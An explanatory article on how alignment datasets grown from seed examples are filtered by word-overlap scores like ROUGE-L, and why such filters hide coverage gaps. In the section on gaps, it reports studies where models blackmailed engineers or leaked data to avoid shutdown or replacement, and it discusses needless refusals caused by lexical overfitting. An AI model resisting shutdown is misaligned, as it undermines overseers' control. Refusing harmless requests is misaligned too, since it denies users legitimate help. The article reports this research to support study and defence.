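# Word-overlap filters and hidden gaps in alignment datasets generated from seed examples

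## How a few seed examples become an alignment dataset

Alignment data is the set of examples that developers use after pretraining to teach a language model how to respond, including when to help, when to refuse and when to defer to a person. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. It gains plenty of knowledge this way but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. For example, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-Instruct* that the pretrained version of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, usually responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text.

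Most items in alignment datasets contain a prompt and either a response worth imitating or two responses with a label for the better one. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on thousands of these items.

People can write the items by hand, but this is slow. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reviews ways of collecting this data, gives the example of Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 prompts and responses written by employees of the software company Databricks. Its quality was good, but the labor involved limited its size. Wang and colleagues also complained that people tend to write language-processing tasks that are already popular among researchers. Generated data therefore promised more varied tasks as well as less labor.

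One way to build an alignment dataset is to start from a seed set, a small collection of examples, usually written by humans. A developer shows some of them to a language model (the generator), asks for more of the same, and keeps the outputs that pass certain filters. The result is a seed-derived dataset. One of the filters is usually lexical, meaning that it rejects a new example whose wording overlaps too much with one already kept. Jiang notes that datasets of this type "often inherit limitations in data variety from the initial seed instructions". The filter may make these limitations hard to notice, because the remaining examples are worded differently and the dataset looks broad even if it holds only the kinds of situation that the seeds suggested.

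### Self-Instruct, step by step

The method follows Self-Instruct, a paper from December 2022. Wang and colleagues, with labmates at the University of Washington, wrote 175 tasks, each with one instruction and one worked example. They aimed for varied and interesting uses of a language model and did not consult existing datasets.

GPT-3 generated new instructions from a prompt that began "Come up with a series of tasks" and listed eight instructions. Six were human-written, and two were ones GPT-3 had generated earlier, included to promote diversity. GPT-3 then continued the list from Task 9 to Task 15 at most.

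GPT-3 then labeled each new instruction as a classification task or not, using a prompt that contained 31 labeled instructions from the seed set. Classification tasks, which have a small set of possible answers (such as "promotion" or "not promotion" for an email), needed separate handling when GPT-3 wrote instances, the input-output pairs for each task. For most tasks, it wrote the input first and then the output. For classification tasks, it wrote the answer first and then an input to fit it, because writing the input first gave unbalanced data. For example, when the task was to detect grammatical errors, it mostly wrote grammatical sentences. The examples in these prompts also came from a fixed set of seed tasks, so the seeds influenced the later steps as well as the first.

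The last step was filtering. A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L score, a word-overlap measure from 0 to 1, was below 0.7 against every instruction already there. Cruder rules dropped items that were too long, too short or repetitive, and instructions with words such as "image" or "graph", since a text-only model usually cannot handle images or graphs. Later prompts could draw on the instructions that passed. The run ended with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances and cost about $600, a little over a cent per instruction.

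The seeds strongly influenced this process because six of the eight places in each prompt went to seeds, however large the pool grew. If every seed had an equal chance of selection, each one appeared in 6/175 of the prompts, or 3.4 percent, throughout the run.

Generated instructions appear in prompts far less often than seeds. Each prompt yields at most seven new instructions, so producing 52,445 instructions takes at least 7,493 prompts. Those prompts have about 45,000 places for seeds and about 15,000 for generated instructions, so on average each seed appears 257 times and each generated instruction 0.29 times. Rejected candidates raise both averages because more prompts are needed, but the ratio stays near 900 to one. If the sampling had not distinguished seeds from generated instructions, only about one prompt in 37 would have contained a seed by the end of the run.

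If none of the 175 seeds involves a user who wants help hiding a mistake from an employer, the generator may still produce such an item without a seed to guide it. But each prompt includes only two generated items, drawn from thousands, so this one will probably have little influence on later items.

This calculation shows how heavily the generator is exposed to the seeds, but that exposure does not confine its output to them. There are about 37 billion ways to choose six seeds from 175, so hardly any two prompts are alike, and the generator can draw on everything it learned in pretraining. Wang and colleagues still expect the seeds to steer the output. They write that the model is more likely to generate coding tasks when the prompt contains coding tasks, and that a more diverse seed set leads to more diverse results. They offer this as a reason for their design but report no run with a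 different seed set, so the size of the effect has to be estimated from other evidence.

### The same recipe from 2023 to 2026

Other groups took up the method within months. In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues reused the same 175 seeds in *Alpaca* with a stronger generator, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which could already follow instructions. They obtained 52,000 instructions for less than $500 and fine-tuned a small model from Meta on them. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred the new model's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test questions came from the Self-Instruct team, who had also written the seeds, so anything that team had not thought to ask was likely to be missing from both the training data and the test. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity.

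Two months later, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried to widen the seeds themselves in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. They started from the 175 tasks and added 20 prompts for what they called adversarial instruction types, questions that a model with fixed knowledge cannot answer or is likely to answer wrongly. The types included questions about future events, questions that need real-time information and questions that need legal expertise. The model proposed topics for each type, such as "Water", and then wrote instructions for each pairing of type and topic. The whole human contribution, including 16 written principles and five worked examples of how to apply them, was fewer than 300 lines. The extra prompts were meant to improve "diversity and coverage", but Sun and colleagues chose the types themselves, and any type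 they left out got no extra prompts.

Pipelines of this kind are still in use. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) aimed to give a chat assistant a stable character, such as a caring or deliberately malicious one. For each of 11 characters, they wrote about ten first-person statements, and for each statement, several prompts to bring out the trait it described. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B then extended the list of prompts by imitating them. The training data also included LIMA, an existing general-purpose dataset, so the seeds did not have to supply all of it.

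In *SpecAlign*, a different team (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tied each seed prompt to a rule in OpenAI's model specification, a long public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. In one seed, a teacher asks for a story about a magical forest for a second-grade class, and the matching rule is that the content should be unobjectionable if shared with children. The team automated the work because specifications are long and change often, and turning them into training data by hand is "slow, brittle, and expensive". Their pipeline stores successful examples to guide later generation. It adds a new example only if its meaning is far enough from those already stored, whereas Self-Instruct tests for word overlap. For general instruction-following, the team still fine-tuned on about 4,000 examples from Alpaca, so data descended from the original 175 seeds was still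 going into new models three and a half years later.

The most recent case uses the fewest seeds. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave in order to study how to detect it. The generator, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received three hand-written examples and a set of "seed axis values" that each new example had to incorporate, to make the outputs more varied. Like the 20 extra prompts of 2023, the axes add variety along dimensions chosen in advance.

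### Diversity, coverage and the reference

Calling data "broad" often conflates diversity and coverage, but a dataset can have one without the other. Diversity is how much the items in a dataset differ from one another. Coverage is how much of a range specified independently of the dataset, such as a range of tasks, situations, harms or languages, the dataset includes. The reference is the list or sample that represents that range.

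A set of 1,000 cooking questions can be diverse, with no two alike and topics ranging from braising and knife care to the history of ketchup, and still contain no medical questions. Measured against a list of 20 subjects that people bring to an assistant, including cooking and medicine, the set covers only one, or 5 percent. The same set might cover 48 of the techniques on a list of 50 cooking techniques.

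Unlike diversity, which depends only on the dataset, coverage has to be measured against a chosen reference, here the 20 subjects. Adding 1,000 even stranger cooking questions could raise the dataset's diversity but would leave its coverage at 5 percent. Adding one question about a child's fever would double the coverage, if one question is enough to count a subject as covered, but would barely change the diversity.

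Better similarity measures do not solve the problem, because they still compare the examples only with each other. Many current measures use embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that a model assigns to texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together. "How do I stop a nosebleed?" and "Blood keeps running from my nostril, what now?" share almost no words, but a good embedding model places them near each other. The 2026 pipeline built on OpenAI's specification compares the embedding of each new example with those of the stored examples and looks at the closest match. This catches paraphrases that a word-overlap filter would miss. But embeddings of the 1,000 cooking questions would show only how widely those questions vary, not that medical questions are missing.

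Any measure computed from the dataset alone has the same limit and cannot show what the dataset lacks. Comparing the dataset with an outside reference can reveal gaps, but only in what the reference covers. If the list of 20 subjects has no entry for requests to act on a user's computer, a dataset can score 100 percent against the list without containing any examples of such requests.

### What a gap does to a model's conduct

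When the training data for a narrow skill has a gap, the result is mostly that the model performs worse on the missing material. A translation model trained without legal contracts will translate them badly, and a bilingual lawyer can spot the errors. Alignment data, by contrast, teaches a model how to behave. In a situation that the data doesn't cover, the model still produces a fluent response or takes an action, and what it does depends on how the rest of its training carries over to that situation.

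In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (May 2026) isolated the effect by first training two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on different synthetic documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences by the value of affordability, the other by a fondness for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same chat transcripts, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. On topics the transcripts never covered, one model preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The transcripts fitted both values equally well, so something outside them caused the difference.

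Li and colleagues call this a toy example, and they planted the difference deliberately. It shows that alignment data can leave a model's behavior undetermined in areas the training didn't cover, but not how often this happens in practice. Their second experiment is closer to real use. It builds on earlier findings, recalled in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), that models from across the industry sometimes took badly misaligned actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on short, single-exchange conversations, then tested them as email agents inside a company. The agent discovers that it may be replaced and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent it.

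Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning left the rate of misaligned actions at 48 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and 14 percent for Qwen3-32B. The rates were 5 and 7 percent when the researchers first trained the models on documents explaining the intended principles and then fine-tuned them on conversations. None of the conversations resembled the email scenario. Adding many more conversations with reasoning also brought Qwen3-32B's rate close to zero. A dataset therefore does not always need examples of a situation to cover it, but its builder cannot assume that the existing examples will generalize that far.

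Other evidence suggests that good conduct spreads as well. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training had not touched. Pretraining may have the opposite influence. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses the hypothesis that models learn from web text about malicious AI to expect AI systems to be malicious. If so, that expectation would affect behavior most in situations the training didn't cover.

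New situations also arise after the dataset is finished. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw failures that none of the existing pre-deployment tests had caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and improved the model's training before restoring limited use.

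## What a word-overlap filter checks and what it lets through

In Self-Instruct, the lexical filter is the only step that compares instructions with one another, so any variety that filtering adds depends on what the filter's similarity score measures.

Lin (2004) proposed ROUGE-L in *ROUGE* as one of several word-overlap scores for quickly comparing a machine's summary with a human one. Builders of instruction datasets later used it to detect repeats.

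### How the score works

ROUGE-L depends on the longest common subsequence of two texts. This is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though other words may come in between. Call its length L, and let the two texts have m and n words. Lin divides L by the length of each text, which gives the fractions L/m and L/n, and combines them. With equal weight on both, the result is their harmonic mean:

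F = 2 × (L/m) × (L/n) / (L/m + L/n) = 2L / (m + n)

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0.

Lin illustrates this with a four-word sentence, "police killed the gunman". The sentence "police kill the gunman" shares three words with it in the same order, so it scores 6/8, or 0.75. "The gunman kill police" also contains three of the words, but only "the gunman" appears in the same order, so it scores 4/8, or 0.5. Lin counts this sensitivity to order as an advantage, since the last sentence reverses who killed whom.

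Self-Instruct rejects a new instruction if it scores 0.7 or higher against any existing one. For two instructions of equal length, the score is the fraction of their words that they share in order. The generated instructions averaged about 16 words. Two instructions of that length can share 11 words in the same order and both stay in the dataset (11/16 is 0.69), but if they share 12, the filter rejects the newer one.

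### Repeats that pass and differences that fail

Suppose the pool contains "Write a short poem about autumn" and the generator produces "Compose brief verses describing the fall season". The two instructions share no words, so L is 0 and the score is 0, the lowest possible. The filter keeps the new instruction, and the dataset now contains the same task twice.

Total mismatches like this are probably rare, because most English sentences share a few common words. But those words carry little of a sentence's meaning. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives the example of "The weather is cold today" and "It is freezing today", which score about 0.44. That score comes entirely from the shared words "is" and "today", because the metric ignores the relation between "cold" and "freezing". Equivalent texts also get low scores in practice. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large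 Language Models* (2025), 37.5 percent of the correct answers had ROUGE-L scores below 20 out of 100 when compared with the reference answers.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how well text matching catches reworded test questions in real training data. They used embeddings and a language-model judge to find training items that pose the same task as a test problem in different words, then ran standard text-matching filters on the confirmed pairs. The best filter removed 6.5 percent of the pairs involving CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 0.27 percent of those involving MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Most of these filters look for long exact matches, such as 13 words in a row, so ROUGE-L with a cutoff of 0.7 would probably catch more. Still, the result suggests that the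 autumn example isn't a rare exception.

A second weakness is that the filter lets through many instructions built from the same template. "Write a story about a dog who learns to swim" has ten words, and "Write a story about a robot that hates Mondays" has nine. They share the first five, so they score 10/19, or 0.53, and the filter keeps both. Any two instructions of at least eight words that share only this opening score at most 5/8, or 0.63. Thousands of story requests can therefore enter the dataset without any two counting as too similar. For a dataset meant to teach conduct, they all represent much the same situation, a harmless request for fiction.

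Even closer copies can pass. "Summarize the article below in one sentence" and "In one sentence, summarize the article below" use the same seven words, but at most four of them appear in the same order in both, so the score is 0.57. A word-for-word copy can also pass if the generator adds enough words to it. Adding six words to the autumn instruction ("that my grandmother would enjoy reading") lowers its score against the original to 12/18, or 0.67.

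The filter also makes the opposite error, which may matter more for alignment data. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program, and a good answer gives the command. "How do I kill a python?" is about a snake, and a good answer might ask whether the animal is dangerous and suggest calling the local wildlife service. The questions have seven and six words and share six in order, so the score is 12/13, or 0.92. If the software treated "Python" and "python" as different words, the score would still be 10/13, or 0.77. Either way, the filter rejects whichever question comes second.

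These two questions form a contrast pair, two prompts with nearly the same wording that call for different responses. The filter is likely to reject one prompt from such a pair because the people who write these pairs keep the wording as close as possible. If two prompts of equal length have at least four words and differ by only one, the filter rejects the second. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote such pairs for *XSTest* by minimally editing safe prompts until they were clearly unsafe, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The full safe prompt, as *aiXamine* (2025) reproduces it, is "How can I kill a Python process?" It scores 0.77 against "How can I kill a person?", so a training set built with this filter could not contain both.

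When a filter removes one half of a pair, the dataset loses the contrast that would teach a model to look past the alarming word. Röttger and colleagues attribute needless refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts too strongly to particular words or phrases. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) provides evidence that matched wording helps. It compared safety training that used about 22,000 general harmless prompts from Alpaca with training that used only 248 harmless prompts, built around words and phrases from the harmful training prompts. Models trained with the Alpaca prompts refused many harmless requests. The 248 matched prompts produced a substantially better balance between safety and usefulness, and in one setup Llama 2 refused far fewer harmless requests while still becoming safer against harmful ones. The experiment did not involve a ROUGE-L filter, which would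 reject only the closest matches, but those matches best isolate the difference a model has to learn.

Contrast pairs can survive in one way, as inputs, because Self-Instruct applies the 0.7 rule only to instructions. If both questions about pythons are inputs under a single instruction, such as "Answer the user's question", the rule never compares them. In datasets where each user message is its own instruction, contrast pairs can't survive this way.

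### Why changing the cutoff does not solve this

Changing the cutoff can't fix these errors, because the pairs that should be rejected score lower than the pair a builder would want to keep. The autumn pair, which is a repeat, scores 0, the two stories score 0.53, and the python pair, which should be kept, scores 0.92. Any cutoff low enough to stop the story template would also reject the python pair.

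Other word-overlap measures give different scores but still rank the examples in the wrong order. *CriticGen* (2026) breaks each text into every run of four consecutive words, then divides the number of runs two texts share by the number of distinct runs across both texts. This ratio is the Jaccard overlap, and the pipeline drops a candidate when its overlap with any kept item exceeds 0.75. The table applies both measures to the examples above.

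| Pair | ROUGE-L | Four-word Jaccard | Would a builder want both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn poem / fall verses | 0 | 0 | No |
| Dog story / robot story | 0.53 | 0.18 | A few, not thousands |
| "Summarize…" / the same words reordered | 0.57 | 0.14 | No |
| Python process / python | 0.92 | 0.75 | Yes |

The python pair's overlap equals the cutoff, so the filter keeps it, since it rejects only pairs with a higher overlap. This measure is generally more lenient toward small edits. Changing one word in the middle of a 16-word instruction breaks four of its 13 runs, which lowers the Jaccard overlap to 0.53, while ROUGE-L stays at 0.94. A builder who switches to Jaccard will keep more contrast pairs but also let in more templates. Any description of a dataset should therefore name the measure along with the cutoff, because a Jaccard cutoff of 0.75 is much looser than a ROUGE-L cutoff of 0.7.

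### The filter cannot add a missing subject

The filter compares a candidate only with items already in the pool. A question about a child's fever will therefore pass easily into a pool of cooking questions, but so will another cooking question that is worded differently. The filter doesn't favor the fever question, and it can't make the generator write questions about fevers.

A word-overlap filter can raise a rare subject's share of the dataset by removing repeats from common subjects. Suppose the generator writes 990 cooking questions and 10 medical ones, and the filter removes half of the cooking questions as repeats and none of the medical ones. The medical share rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent. If the generator writes no medical questions, the share stays at zero whatever the cutoff.

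*SEDI-INSTRUCT* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025), a project to make Self-Instruct cheaper, may provide an example of such a gap. The team started from the Self-Instruct seeds and trained Meta's Llama-3-8B on about 30,000 generated instructions. The model did reasonably well on general benchmarks, but in the team's case studies it answered harmful requests that Meta's own instruction-tuned version refused. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they had not given serious attention to safety. They got the model to refuse by adding safety instructions to its prompt. Making the filter stricter or looser would not have done so, because neither change makes a generator write harmful requests paired with refusals.

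### Distance from the seeds as evidence of novelty

Researchers often reuse the same score later as evidence that the finished data is new. In Self-Instruct, the pool starts with the 175 seeds, so every generated instruction added to it had already scored below 0.7 against each seed. Wang and colleagues then computed each generated instruction's highest ROUGE-L score against the seeds, plotted the results, and concluded that a decent number of the new instructions did not overlap much with the seeds.

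Part of that result was certain in advance, because the filter had already removed every instruction that would have scored 0.7 or higher. The low scores do show that GPT-3 wasn't just making small edits to the seeds, which would have put the scores just below the cutoff. They don't show that the tasks are new, because a paraphrase of a seed can score as low as an instruction on a subject the seeds don't cover. If "Write a short poem about autumn" were a seed, the line about brief verses and the fall season could score as low as a completely new task.

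In *REFINE-AF*, Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025) repeated the Self-Instruct procedure with three smaller open models (two versions of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B), keeping the same seeds, prompt mix and cutoff. From a plot of the instructions' distances from the seeds, they also concluded that a notable proportion of the instructions had minimal overlap with the seeds.

Roy and colleagues also compared 15,000 instructions from each model with the original Self-Instruct dataset, which came from a different and much larger generator. On average, an instruction's closest match in that dataset scored about 0.62. For two 16-word instructions, that means about ten words in common in the same order. Roy and colleagues read this as a sign that small models can write instructions as good as those of a large one. But it may also be that different generators produce much the same instructions when given the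 same seeds and prompt format. The average score isn't enough to decide between these explanations, because the best match among some 52,000 candidates will often be fairly close by chance. A useful baseline would be the same calculation for instructions that people wrote without seeing the seeds. An average of 0.4 for those would make the shared seeds a likely cause of the overlap, while the overlap would mean little if they averaged 0.6.

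Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also make the argument from distance in *SeRL*, where they generated math problems from 500 seeds. Most of the new problems had low ROUGE-L scores against the seeds, which they took to show that the model was not merely imitating the seeds. Yet they had put seeds into every prompt to keep the new problems in "the same distribution as the initial one". These statements can both be true, because the new problems differed from the seeds in wording but kept to the intended subject matter, and ROUGE-L measures only the difference in wording.

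### What a stricter or looser cutoff costs

Later projects have often reused the 0.7 threshold instead of testing alternatives. Fang and colleagues chose it "following the prior work", although math problems are rather different from general instructions. Kim and colleagues found that Self-Instruct has to generate 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000 at 0.7, so about 58 percent are discarded. This proportion grows with the pool because each new candidate is compared with more existing instructions.

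They raised the cutoff to 0.85, which discards only about 20 percent. To limit the harm from the extra repeats, they changed the order of the training data. They turned every instruction into a vector, reduced the vectors to a few dimensions and divided that space into 16 regions. Each training batch then took one instruction from each region, so near-copies were less likely to land in the same batch. This makes each batch more varied but adds nothing to the dataset as a whole.

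Collecting 10,000 instructions took 36 percent fewer calls to the generator. The looser cutoff alone could explain nearly all of that reduction. If it raises the share of instructions kept from about 50 to 80 percent, the number generated for each one kept falls from 2 to 1.25, or by 37.5 percent.

Kim and colleagues report an improvement of 5.2 percent over Self-Instruct, but the average score across their four benchmarks rose only from 46.1 to 46.9. The 5.2 percent figure matches the average of the four relative gains, and most of it comes from AlpacaEval, which counts how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's. The AlpacaEval score rose from 4.6 to 5.4 percent, a relative gain of 17 percent, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 56.5 to 56.6. The new method also replaced some of the seeds during the run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect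 of the cutoff. It still suggests that keeping many more near-repeats need not hurt general benchmark scores, at least when other parts of the pipeline also change.

Replacing seeds can also reduce a dataset's coverage. Kim and colleagues scored each seed by the share of instructions from its prompts that survived the ROUGE-L filter, and they removed the lowest scorers. The low scorers included seeds about sorting a list of numbers and writing a regular expression, a pattern for matching text (both 0.62). Seeds about the harm in a stereotype and about writing a recommendation letter scored around 0.8. The team concluded that creative seeds may be better at generating diverse data. But people can ask for a sorted list in a limited number of ways, so new tasks of that type will share wording with old ones even when the content differs. Selecting seeds this way could gradually remove subjects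 with formulaic language from the dataset while improving its word-overlap scores.

One remedy is to set a separate cutoff for each type of task. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a paper on evaluating Russian-language models, measured how similar expert-written instructions of the same type are to each other and set the cutoff at the 95th percentile, for both a character-overlap score and embedding similarity. If experts' instructions for one task naturally resemble each other, generated ones may too. A language model then judged whether items above the cutoff were real duplicates. This last step could in principle keep a contrast pair, but an earlier step had already removed every item with an embedding similarity above 0.8.

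Direct evidence also supports the ordinary filter. Fang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on their generated math problems with and without each of their filters. Removing the ROUGE-L filter lowered the scores on all five math benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of medium-difficulty problems, the score fell from 52.6 to 48.8, which erased most of the gain over the model's score of 47.6 before this training. On a benchmark of problems that involve tables, the score fell from 70.6 to 64.6, and the smallest drop on any benchmark was 0.4 points. The experiment used one small model and tested only math, the subject of the seeds, so it supports removing repeats within a subject but provides no evidence about subjects the seeds left out.

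Math also includes the kind of repetition the filter catches best. A generator can easily produce the same train problem again and again with new numbers. "A train travels 60 miles in 2 hours. What is its average speed?" has 13 words, counting the numbers, and a version with 90 miles and 3 hours shares 11 of them, for a score of 0.85. The filter removes the second version without anyone having to anticipate that kind of repetition.

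The filter needs little computation. Comparing every pair among 52,000 instructions takes about 1.4 billion short calculations, which is manageable for a computer, and no language model has to run. *CriticGen* speeds up its search with MinHash, a technique that quickly finds likely matches so that the exact comparison runs only on those.

The filter is also easy to audit, because every rejection has a score that an auditor can recompute by hand and a specific earlier item that caused it. A builder who logs both, along with the rejected text, can later search the discarded items for contrast pairs and restore them. Without that log, no one can recover the pairs or tell from the finished dataset that they ever existed.

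## How far generated data gets from its seeds

Low word overlap with the seeds doesn't show that a dataset has moved beyond them. A more direct test is to vary the number of seeds, keep the dataset size nearly constant, and train a model on each version. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Self-Instruct, did this with math problems in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*.

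### Seven seeds or 747

The seeds came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems written by people. TensorFlow's dataset catalog lists 7,473 problems in the GSM8K training set. For the first dataset, GPT-4.1 rewrote each of the first 0.1 percent of these problems 999 times. For the next, it rewrote each of the first 0.2 percent 499 times, and so on up to 10 percent, with nine rewrites per seed. GPT-5.2 wrote step-by-step solutions. Each dataset also included its seeds.

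Seven seeds with 999 rewrites each make 7,000 problems, and 747 seeds with nine rewrites each make 7,470. The second dataset has about 100 times as many seeds but is only a few percent larger.

The team fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on each of the seven datasets and tested it on GSM8K's separate test problems. Accuracy rose clearly with the number of seeds. Accuracy also rose for a 3B model, but that model did well even with few seeds. This suggests that a more capable model depends less on the breadth of its fine-tuning data.

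An eighth dataset contained one rewrite of every training problem and none of the originals. Models trained on it beat models trained on the original GSM8K problems at both sizes, so generated problems are not inherently worse. The two datasets cover much the same range of problems, and the advantage probably came from GPT-5.2's solutions. The result also makes it unlikely that the datasets with more seeds did better just because they included more original problems.

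### How the two measures work

Wang, Manole and colleagues wanted a score that would reveal a narrow dataset before anyone trained a model on it. They turned every problem and solution into an embedding and compared each dataset with the eighth, which they used as the reference. The original problems would have made a poor reference because GPT-4.1 writes in a different style from GSM8K's human authors, so the scores would have reflected differences in style as well as content.

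Both scores come from three average distances:

- N is the distance from an item in the dataset to the nearest item in the reference.
- T is the distance when the dataset must be spread over the whole reference, so that every reference item receives an equal share, in whatever way keeps the total distance smallest. Mathematicians call this optimal transport.
- K is the distance between two items drawn at random from the reference, which sets the scale.

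The scores are then:

Fidelity = exp(−N / K)

Diversity = exp(−(T − N) / K)

Suppose the reference has one cooking question and one medical question, 10 units apart, and the dataset has two copies of the cooking question. Both copies match a reference question exactly, so N is 0 and fidelity is 1. To cover the reference evenly, one copy would have to move 10 units to the medical question, an average of 5 per copy, so T is 5. K is also 5, because two random draws from the reference pick different questions half the time. Diversity is exp(−1), or 0.37. Replacing one copy with the medical question would raise it to 1.

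The score depends on a reference, so it measures coverage, although the paper calls it diversity. It has to be read together with fidelity. For example, two copies of a history question that lies 10 units from both reference questions would get a perfect diversity score, since N and T are both 10. Only the fidelity of 0.14 would show the problem.

The team first checked the diversity and fidelity scores on ten collections of Wikipedia articles and academic papers with known topics. Adding topics raised diversity in all ten, while fidelity mostly stayed flat. In the math experiment, the correlation between diversity and the 1B model's accuracy was 0.973, where 1 is a perfect upward straight-line relationship. The correlation between fidelity and accuracy was −0.670 and not statistically significant (p = 0.099).

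The fidelity result is weak evidence that fidelity doesn't matter. With seven datasets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 in size to reach the usual 5 percent threshold, and the team had designed the datasets to have similar fidelity. The 0.973 correlation between diversity and accuracy also needs some care, because both rose with the number of seeds, and two quantities that rise together over seven points will usually correlate strongly. The number of seeds alone might have predicted accuracy about as well.

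### The prompt asked for similar problems

The largest caveat is that the team asked GPT-4.1 to "Write another problem similar to this one." They encouraged creativity with names and contexts but wanted a problem with the same structure as the seed. A dataset grown this way from seven seeds will contain roughly seven kinds of problem by design. The team needed datasets of known narrowness to test their measure, and this was a sensible way to build them.

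The experiment is good evidence that narrow data produces a weaker model, even when the dataset is large. It provides much less evidence that using only a few seeds makes the data narrow when the model is prompted for something new. Self-Instruct, for example, mixes eight tasks in each prompt, which gives the model more room to combine the examples or depart from them. The team also tested only one selection of seeds at each size, so a different seven problems might have given better or worse results.

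The rewrites show how little a word-overlap filter would catch. One worked example in the prompt turns a problem about Natalia, who sells clips in April and half as many in May, into one about Ryan, who sells packs of gum in September and twice as many in October. The two problems have 31 and 30 words and share 15 in the same order, for a ROUGE-L score of 0.49. A filter with the usual cutoff of 0.7 would keep both. The team also tried several clustering methods on the embeddings and found no clearly separate groups, even in data generated from a handful of problems.

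### From 170 bugs to 4,275

A second project, *RXSynth* (Eslamloo and Roy, 2026), started from real software bugs and asked the generator for more novelty. Eslamloo and Roy wanted to study runtime exceptions, which are errors that stop a Java program while it runs. In four collections containing 3,202 bugs, they found only 170 usable pairs of a faulty method (a self-contained block of code) and its repaired version.

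Claude Opus 4.7 was then prompted with one or two real pairs at a time and told to write new pairs with the same kind of mistake and fix, but different names, subject matter and logic. After automated checks, 4,275 new pairs remained, about 25 for each real one.

These pairs look new by the usual word-overlap test. None copied a seed, and the closest match shared less than half of its five-token sequences with the nearest real method. They also resembled the real methods in overall size and complexity once 13 unusually large real pairs were excluded.

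The resemblance weakened for long methods. The typical generated method had as many statements as its seeds when the seeds had fewer than 15, but only about 81 percent as many when they had more than 25, even though most prompts specified a target length. Generated methods also left out ordinary code unrelated to the bug. For errors involving positions in a piece of text, real methods accessed an array 0.86 times on average, compared with 0.02 times for generated ones.

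If alignment data behaves similarly, a seed in which a user buries a dangerous request in a long, confused email thread may produce new examples that keep the request but leave out the thread. A model trained on them would get little practice at finding dangerous requests buried in long text. RXSynth contains only code, so this is a possibility to check for in alignment data.

Eslamloo and Roy conclude that structures that are absent from the seeds, or that the generator reproduces badly, stay poorly represented "even if many more synthetic descendants are generated". Their measurements more strongly support the claim about bad reproduction. The seeds included long methods, but the generator shortened them, so adding a few more long seeds might not be enough. The claim about absent structures is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing a type of seed and checking whether the generator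 could still produce that type.

### Recording which seeds produced each item

Each generated pair in RXSynth includes the identifiers of the real bugs shown in its prompt. Eslamloo and Roy used this provenance record to detect a leak that a word-overlap check would have missed.

They trained models on the generated pairs to judge whether a single method was faulty, then tested them on the 170 real pairs that had served as seeds. To avoid testing a model on the seeds of its own training data, they split the real bugs into five groups. For each group, they removed every generated pair descended from its bugs, trained a model on the rest, and tested it on that group.

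Each model's score is its ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random faulty method as more suspicious than a random repaired one, so 0.5 is chance. With the descendants removed, seven types of model scored between 0.55 and 0.61. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.57 in that test but 0.83 when the descendants stayed in. Training on real bugs alone, with related bugs kept apart, gave about 0.64.

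The score was still 0.81 after the researchers cut the overlapping training set to 2,720 pairs, so its larger size doesn't explain the jump. Copying doesn't explain it either, so the generated methods must have retained something specific to their seeds that the random forest could use but the overlap scores did not capture. The low scores without the leak are weaker evidence about the breadth of the data, because training on real bugs was only slightly better and it is hard to judge a method without seeing the code around it.

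Builders of alignment datasets can make the same mistake if they use the same few hand-written examples both to generate training data and to test the model. Testing on a random held-out part of the generated data doesn't avoid the problem. In the math experiment, the team chose the best version of each model using 200 problems held out from that model's own dataset. For the dataset with seven seeds, nearly all of those 200 were rewrites of the same seven problems. High accuracy on them wouldn't show whether the model could solve other kinds of problem, so the separate GSM8K test mattered.

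A provenance record is most useful when each prompt contains few seeds. RXSynth used one or two per prompt, and 61 to 78 percent of its pairs could be kept for training in the test described above. Self-Instruct used six per prompt. If its builders had set aside a fifth of the seeds for testing, only about 26 percent of prompts would have contained none of the test seeds. The usable share would have been even smaller, because each prompt also included generated instructions, which had seeds of their own. A builder who wants to run this test should decide on it before generating the data.

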